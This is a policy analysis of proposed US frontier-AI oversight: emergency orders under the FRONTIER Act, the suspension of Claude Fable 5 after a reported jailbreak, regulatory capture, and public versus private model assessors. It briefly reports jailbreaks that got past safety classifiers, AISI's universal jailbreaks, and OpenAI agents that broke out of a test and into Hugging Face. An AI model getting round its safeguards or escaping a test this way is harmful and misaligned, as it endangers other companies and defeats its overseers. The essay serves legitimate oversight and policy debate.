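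The deadline may encourage hasty advice, because an official who is still undecided on day 59 will soon lose any influence over the release unless they recommend something. The bill would also require a review after each substantial modification. A developer that substantially modified its main model four times a year could spend between 120 and 240 days waiting. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, would need to exclude improved safeguards from the definition of a substantial modification, or a company that found a flaw in its safeguards might have to ask permission to fix it.

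Congress could combine the better parts of each bill by requiring developers to give access for testing, setting a firm deadline, and then letting them release the model regardless of what testers report. Officials would learn what the model can do without being able to block its release. They would need a separate power to stop the use of the rare model that is too dangerous to leave in use.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create an oversight body. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Homeland Security Department would make companies keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Representative Lieu,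 who introduced the bill in July 2026 with Representative Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

The complaint about delay hardly applies to this power, because it starts with an incident and no product has to wait for permission. The bill's weakness is its coverage. A system must have cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On that description, a new system might escape the law until it had sold well for a year. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach at Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered that breach, which began inside a structured test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

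### The order of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 offers a voluntary framework for early government access and disclaims mandatory licensing. Its opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

Worries about delay had already shaped the executive order. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. R Street reports that Trump dropped the longer period after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China's.

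The order formally gave officials no approval to withhold, but a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can hurt it in other ways. By the end of June, OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Shortly after the government shut off a competitor's best model, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

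### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AISI helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

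At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned businesses that their internal tools might still be sending requests to the suspended models without anyone noticing.

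The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

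Anthropic said it had seen only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested, including an older and weaker one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. Several could also find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Much of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

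Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

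Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes his letter ending the controls. In the letter, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

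Commerce may not have had the authority to issue its order. It used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it now needs an export licence, without first publishing a rule for comment. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the argument for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods, and that a powerful model with civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to control. Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thought the legal basis plausible, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

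Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, but under the department's own rules, merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

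In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein sees this as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover such access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

### Why both sides cite the case

Opponents of an oversight body see the case as evidence of what officials do with power over models. R Street calls the order the preclearance regime that the White House had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process. The order came three days after the model's release, so it was not strictly preclearance, but from then on Anthropic needed official permission to offer the model to foreigners. Commerce did not impose similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

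R Street also points to Anthropic's history with the administration. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

None of this proves a political motive. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the government restored access within three weeks. But the claim about leverage holds up well here, because a company in Anthropic's position cannot easily tell a safety order from a punishment, and that doubt alone gives it a reason to be more agreeable in its next dispute with the Pentagon.

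R Street's warning about foreign customers is more speculative. R Street expects other countries to build their own AI or find other suppliers, now that they know Washington can switch off an American model without explanation. A bank in Frankfurt, say, could reasonably fear losing access, but a 19-day suspension may not make many customers leave.

Supporters of a statute cite the case because the officials had so few rules to follow. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should have such a power but objected to how it had acted. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

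The supporters have the better of this argument, though the objectors are right about how officials can behave. The lack of an oversight body did not protect Anthropic in June 2026. No statute on advanced AI gave anyone the power to recall a model, so Commerce looked for that power in export law. It acted on a report from another company, not on official testing. A government that can test a model has a better chance of recognising a false alarm, and Commerce's own evaluation office later gave a favourable opinion of the safeguards.

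The case does support a different prediction, that official control would expand gradually. An order about one jailbreak ended with a company promising to work with officials on its future releases and a cabinet secretary speaking of approval, all within a month of an executive order that ruled out mandatory preclearance. Such informal approval may be worse than a licence, because no law sets out what a company must do to get it.

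The case also weakens the argument for approving every model in advance. Anthropic could cut off its users within hours because the model ran on servers rather than on users' own computers. For such a model, an emergency order after release can prevent much of the harm that a review before release would, without delaying harmless models. The order would come too late if the damage happened quickly or if people had already downloaded the weights. So if Congress wants compulsory review before release, the strongest case is for reviewing very capable open models.

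### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. An order could cover the model's development and the company's internal use of it, as well as its release.

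The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary decided that the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order without notice, but would have to give written reasons and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

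If the developer receives a provisional order on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and must prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest.

To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order before then, with a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary issues it on 14 April, it expires on 13 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

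| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable |
| Hearing | Developer can ask for one within 10 days | Only after the hearing decision, or if nobody asked for a hearing in time |
| Court review | Only constitutional claims, unless a final order follows | Federal district court in Washington, then appeal |
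| Publication | Not required when issued | Required, with redactions |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |

Each order must also state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary has to lift the restrictions once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks to have them lifted. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

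### Would the safeguards have mattered?

The written finding would have improved on the Fable letter, which Anthropic says gave no specific details of the government's concern. But the finding has to meet a looser test than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The disaster need not be close, as long as the risk exists now.

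Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could do the same thing, might not help under the bill. Assistance with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer, but the separate exclusion for public information applies only when people can get it from something other than a foundation model. If five companies sold equally dangerous models, the Secretary could arguably restrict just one. A court could ask why the others were not restricted, since judges expect agencies to explain why they treat similar cases differently.

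The requirement for evidence has another gap. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the department has published. The section on emergency orders does not require the department to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to. An independent verification organization that found an imminent risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without such a warning. This falls short of Amodei's proposal, which would base the decision on an outside assessment.

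In the Fable case, Sacks and Anthropic gave different accounts of what the government had asked for before the order. The rules on notice call for a formal notice and a chance to fix the problem, which would have left a record of what officials asked for and how the company replied. Even if Lutnick had skipped the notice as too slow, he would have had to explain why to four congressional committees within three days.

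The hearing is weaker than it sounds, because the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would decide whether it was justified. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The obligation to disclose the evidence may therefore help a developer more than the hearing, because the developer can use the evidence later in court.

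Expiry dates only partly answer the fear of an indefinite ban. A provisional order and one final order could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months. In that time, at the rate AISI measured, the best models would almost double the length of hacking task they can complete, and a competitor could take most of the customers. Three renewals would extend the ban to more than a year. But the Secretary would have to defend the restriction again every 90 days, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to keep proving its case. Who bears the burden of proof matters a good deal when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

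The biggest gap is in court review. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lifted the provisional order or let it lapse, a judge might never consider whether the danger was real. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the same thing could have happened again under this bill without an ordinary court challenge. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a few weeks may be long enough to force a concession from a company.

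One reason to keep judges out at first is that a hurried ruling, made without technical evidence, could do great harm if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. Congress could instead allow a quick, limited review after a week, in which the court would ask only whether the Secretary had some evidence of the kind of risk the bill defines. Officials could still act overnight, but they would expect to have to explain themselves soon afterward.

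Reports to Congress would discourage misuse but not prevent it. The committees would receive every order, notice of how each one ended, and a summary twice a year of how the Secretary had used the power. They could hold hearings but could not cancel an order. With Democrats in control of both chambers from January 2027, the committees would at least have a political interest in questioning the Trump administration.

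The bill also lets an order restrict a model's use by particular persons or categories of persons. This could make an order much narrower than a total ban, for instance by keeping a model available to hospitals and security teams. It would also give the Secretary power over customers, which Altman disliked, and a way to favour some of them. Requiring the Secretary to tie each of these restrictions to the danger in the written finding would reduce the risk of favouritism.

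The exclusivity clause addresses the problem that the Fable case exposed most clearly. It would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these emergency orders. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction on that ground. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan likewise describes the orders as the exclusive means of imposing such restrictions.

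But whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter relied on provisions about military intelligence and emerging technology. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could still cite those provisions and claim that the order had nothing to do with an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could answer that an imminent catastrophe was in substance the real reason, and a judge would have to decide. Officials might thus escape the clause by claiming a smaller danger. Pressure through government contracts, like the Pentagon's in February, would also fall outside the clause. Congress could remove most of the incentive to look for another statute by extending the clause to any order that restricts a frontier model because of what it can do, whatever the size of the risk.

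## The objection that a central body would be captured, incapable or redundant

Other critics expect a central oversight body to be weak, whereas the last objection assumed it would be strong enough to get in a developer's way. They predict that the largest developers would steer its decisions, that its staff could not keep up with the models, or that existing agencies, courts and private auditors would do the job better.

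The charges of capture and incapacity are in tension, because a company gains little from controlling an office that can do nothing. The obvious way to make the office more competent is to hire people from the leading laboratories, but that also makes it more likely to share the laboratories' views.

### The case that laboratories want regulation

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because a few companies care intensely about their industry's rules while millions of customers barely notice them. The economist Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that regulation often has two kinds of supporter. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support out of conviction and bootleggers support because it removes their legal competition for a day.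 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source rivals.

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks in October 2025, when he was the White House's lead AI official. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Free-market groups had made the general case earlier. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (Chilson and Thierer, 2023), written for the Federalist Society, warned that a licensing agency would favour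 the companies already in the market.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Rules on advanced AI cost money, and large laboratories can bear the cost more easily than their rivals.
2. Large laboratories therefore ask for such rules.
3. They know more about the subject than anyone in government, so they will steer the body that applies the rules.
4. The body will end up protecting them from competition instead of protecting the public.

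### Who would bear the cost

For reporting and auditing, the first premise is mostly false. The 2024 rule would have covered at most 15 rich companies, and only developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have to hire an outside assessor. In a similar reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported was aimed at large companies. A rule that costs OpenAI millions and start-ups nothing is unlikely to protect OpenAI from them.

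But a federal rule could also burden a large rival. Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's xAI meets California's transparency law with a barebones safety framework, well below what its competitors publish. If a federal rule set a higher minimum, xAI would have to spend money on work that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would gain commercially, and Sacks could fairly say so, but the public might gain as well. A law requiring good brakes also benefits carmakers that already fit them, and that is not a reason to oppose the law.

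The premise that regulation would favor established companies is much stronger for pre-deployment approval. Every newcomer with a covered model would have to pass review, and a company with many lawyers and contacts at the agency would get through faster. Strict limits on publishing model weights would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models, since free alternatives undercut them.

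### What they have lobbied for

The best evidence for the capture objection is Sam Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, in which he said a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. But when legislators wrote actual bills, the large companies mostly tried to stop or soften them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of the new agency the bill would have created, before concluding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company planning to capture an agency would be unlikely to ask for its removal.

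The laboratories also spend money against each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Stigler's theory works best when the firms in an industry share the same aims, so it applies less well to AI companies, which clearly disagree about regulation.

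In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state laws on advanced AI into federal law and then stop the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also asked for a stronger CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. A single national rule would save OpenAI trouble and remove the risk of a harsher state law, but it would do little to keep smaller rivals out.

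The June 2026 executive order is a clearer example of industry influence. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks joined the industry's lobbying against the earlier draft, and that the signed version gave companies significant influence over which models it would cover. Sacks called the cut in early access from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying a release. He also said the order should apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine new versions.

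Companies helped decide which of their own products the government would examine, which is close to a textbook case of capture. But the result was lighter oversight, and the man who had accused Anthropic of capturing regulators sided with the industry. The episode also shows that companies can influence policy without an oversight body to capture, since they and their allies went directly to the White House.

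Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers consider a problem, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. These are the opinions of a small group and don't measure how much influence companies have, but they also suggest that Sacks is wrong about the direction of the danger. The third premise holds, since the laboratories will try to steer any office that matters to them, but a captured office would more probably regulate them too lightly than keep competitors out of their market.

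### The American record

Critics who doubt that government can judge advanced models can find much support in CAISI's history. The Biden administration set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, though either company could have stopped cooperating at any time. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a version of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their launches.

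In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and continued to test for what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

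CAISI's new task of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology deserves more attention than its change of name. An office that both argues against foreign rules for a company's products and tests those products has a conflict of interest, even without any lobbying.

By November 2026 the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a division with $10 million a year and no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The office has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress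 began asking why.

Ten million dollars is very little for this work. It would pay for 33 specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing power. A developer that barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend that much on AI every 26 hours. Recruitment is also hard, because most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 and the leading laboratories pay experienced researchers several times as much.

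Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had meanwhile asked the office's staff to report informally to the White House. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people quoted by ABC News think the move could bring the office more prominence and money, while others fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The findings are no longer public, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

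The objection is correct about CAISI as it stands, but it is less convincing about government in general, because most of these problems come from decisions that a president or Congress could reverse. Even in this state, CAISI tested Claude Fable 5's old and new safeguards within about two weeks in June 2026, though the public knows its conclusion only from Anthropic.

### The British comparison

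Britain's AISI is the best evidence that a government can do this work. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by an ABC News report that its American counterpart's is about an eighth as large. AISI has recruited from AI labs, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its measurements of models' hacking ability are among the most useful public evidence of what advanced models can do.

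AISI's work testing safeguards also suggests that a government body can be technically competent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

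AISI cannot fine a developer, delay a release or order a repair. This limits what it can achieve, but it also makes the institute less attractive to capture and gives companies less reason to hide things from it. It also means the institute depends on their goodwill. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not given the institute the pre-release access they had promised at a summit the previous November. Access improved later, but the institute still has a reason to go easy on companies that can shut it out.

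An American copy of AISI would therefore answer most of the objection about incapacity, if it were funded. It would not help with developers that declined to take part. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to give access for testing, while leaving any power to act on the results with another body.

### Building the office before the emergency

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient. He proposed one amendment to authorize $100 million and another to remove the cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew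 the right numbers.

He and Trahan had already used the larger figure in a discussion draft that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). FedScoop reported that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. Bullock adds that it would have taken CAISI out of NIST, which doesn't regulate, and given it the power to make rules and license outside auditors. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. For 2026, it provided at most $10 million.

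Bullock gives the main argument for spending early. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country will probably need serious regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry out. No government can acquire the necessary skill in days, or even months, so it should start now. Bullock cites the suspension of Claude Fable 5 as an example of the improvisation that happens without this preparation.

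A sceptic can reject the first step, but the argument holds if there is even a modest chance that it is true. At $100 million a year, ten years of preparation would cost $1 billion. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, the invented figure used above, that spending would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point.

The assumption that capacity lasts once built is weaker. The US AI Safety Institute had a head start of almost three years, but its successor was losing directors by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bullock concedes that Lutnick's department might not treat the work as a priority, but thinks the legal framework would be useful to a later, more willing administration. That is true of legal powers, which remain on the statute book, but skilled staff leave.

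The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the discussion draft in July, dropped this part of the plan. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who could charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no other funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". This criticism is fair on the July text, which gave the new official a lot to do within 180 days and almost no staff.

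### Whether other agencies could do it

Thierer of R Street has long argued that America already has enough regulators for AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use it, bank regulators supervise lenders that use it, and courts award damages when it hurts someone. These bodies understand the settings in which AI is used, and the setting determines how much harm a mistake does. An invented fact that would be a nuisance in a chat is dangerous in an infusion pump, and an official who knows pumps will see the danger sooner than one who knows only models.

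The argument that sector agencies make a central body redundant is a good one about uses of AI, but it doesn't address dangers that arise before a model is put to a particular use. No sector agency is responsible for a thief who copies a model's weights, or for agents that escape from a test and attack another company. Sector agencies would also repeat each other's work, because hospitals, banks and carmakers use software built on the same few models. If ten agencies each needed 20 specialists to examine those models, the government would have to hire 200 people of a kind it already struggles to recruit. It makes more sense for one office to test the models and for the sector agencies to judge what people build with them.

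Britain ended up with roughly that arrangement. In March 2023 its government decided to leave AI to existing regulators rather than create a new one. By November it set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) because none of those regulators could test the most advanced models.

The sector agencies support the case for specialised public bodies. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. Carmakers also run crash tests, but hardly anyone considers the public ones redundant.

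### Private assessors

The most serious alternative to government testing is testing by licensed private organizations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It therefore wants Congress to set one public standard and let competing assessors find better ways to check whether it is met. This would avoid federal pay limits and keep most company secrets out of government files. It would also reduce the risk that a single office adopts a bad test and makes everyone use it.

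Under the FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would license these independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Panels of outside experts could advise on granting and revoking licences.

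The developer would have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, subject only to security restrictions narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The assessor would have to describe any significant restriction in its report. It would send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not quietly negotiate the wording before officials saw it. If new information later undermined the report's conclusions, the assessor would have seven days to tell both of them.

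Developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed one that could take on a client, so the duty would never start if no applicant met the conditions. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary granted the first such licence that December, the duty would start in December 2028.

The bill's standard is hard for a private company to apply. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor can test whether a safeguard stops a known jailbreak, but it has no special expertise in weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. Elected governments usually make that kind of decision. Private assessors can therefore replace much of a public body's technical work, but not all of its judgement.

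The bill also does not clearly penalize a developer that responds promptly to a bad report but fixes nothing. Bullock made the same criticism of the June draft. The developer must say what it will do, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough, but the penalties cover developers that hire no assessor, refuse access or fail to respond. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Fathom, too, wants the government to have more ways to press companies before a catastrophe is imminent, which is when the emergency orders would become available.

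### Who pays and who chooses

Fathom counts on competition to improve the assessors, but Bullock argues that if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit, he says, discourages them from approving companies without proper scrutiny. He was describing Illinois's audit law, but the same reasoning applies to any system in which companies can switch auditors.

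Leniency pays an assessor when

s × F > r × V

where s is the chance that a harsh report loses the client, F the value of that client's future business, r the chance that leniency costs the assessor its licence, and V the value of the licence. Suppose a client is worth $20 million and a harsh report has a 30% chance of driving it away, for an expected loss of $6 million. The licence is worth $100 million, but there is only a 2% chance of losing it over a lenient report, for an expected loss of $2 million. A purely commercial assessor will be lenient, and will stay lenient until the chance of losing the licence exceeds 6%.

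The July text includes measures meant to raise r. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the assessor shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Officials can also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. These measures are sensible, though the revocation rule gives assessors a reason to list every conceivable flaw. The rule may also apply too rarely. If a careless assessor's work has a 1% chance each year of leading to a visible failure, the assessor has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10).

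The bill weakens the other deterrent, lawsuits. A licensed assessor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations would risk assessing a model that might do billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity would also cover careless assessors, so deterring carelessness would depend almost entirely on the licence.

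The bill has stricter payment rules for the yearly audits of large developers than for licensed assessors. In those audits, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and fees may not depend on the result. The section on licensed assessors has no such bans and leaves conflicts of interest to later rules. Even a ban on fees tied to results would not stop a developer from hiring someone more lenient the next year.

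A field experiment in India suggests a better remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories polluted less.

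The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that assignment alone would work. Also, a second team can re-measure the concentration of smoke, whereas two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the company no longer picks them.

The bill's check on the assessors is a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and not for the Commerce Department. The report would cover how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. It could reveal a market in which two firms depend on five clients for their income. But the office could only study the market and recommend changes.

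### The White House accord

The companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology leaders including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Amodei and Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies are to have internal teams that monitor their models during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees that receive the results and make sure managers fix the problems.

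The board committees are a useful idea, since a bad report is harder to hide once directors have read it. Otherwise, the accord has the weaknesses Bullock describes. Nobody licenses the assessors, the companies choose them, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News. But signatories will find it difficult to argue that outside assessment is unworkable or would expose the companies' secrets.

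### The proposed Office of AI Security

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Two of the changes bear directly on these objections. The government, instead of the developer, would assign the evaluators, and the Senate would have to confirm the head of an Office of AI Security.

| Proposal | Office | Money |
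|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | CAISI, inside NIST, with an acting director | $10 million a year |
| House Science Committee bill, June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | $20 million a year authorized |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI outside NIST, with power to make rules | $100 million a year authorized |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Registration fees only |
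| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head | Depends on the full text |

Assigning assessors to developers would reduce s in the formula almost to zero, because an assessor could no longer lose a client by being honest. But if officials can pick any assessor, an administration could send the harshest one to a company it dislikes and the gentlest to one it favors. Anthropic's experience that year is a reason to take this risk seriously. Random assignment from a list of qualified assessors would mostly prevent it, as long as the list was long enough. The developer should also be able to object to an assessor that works for a competitor.

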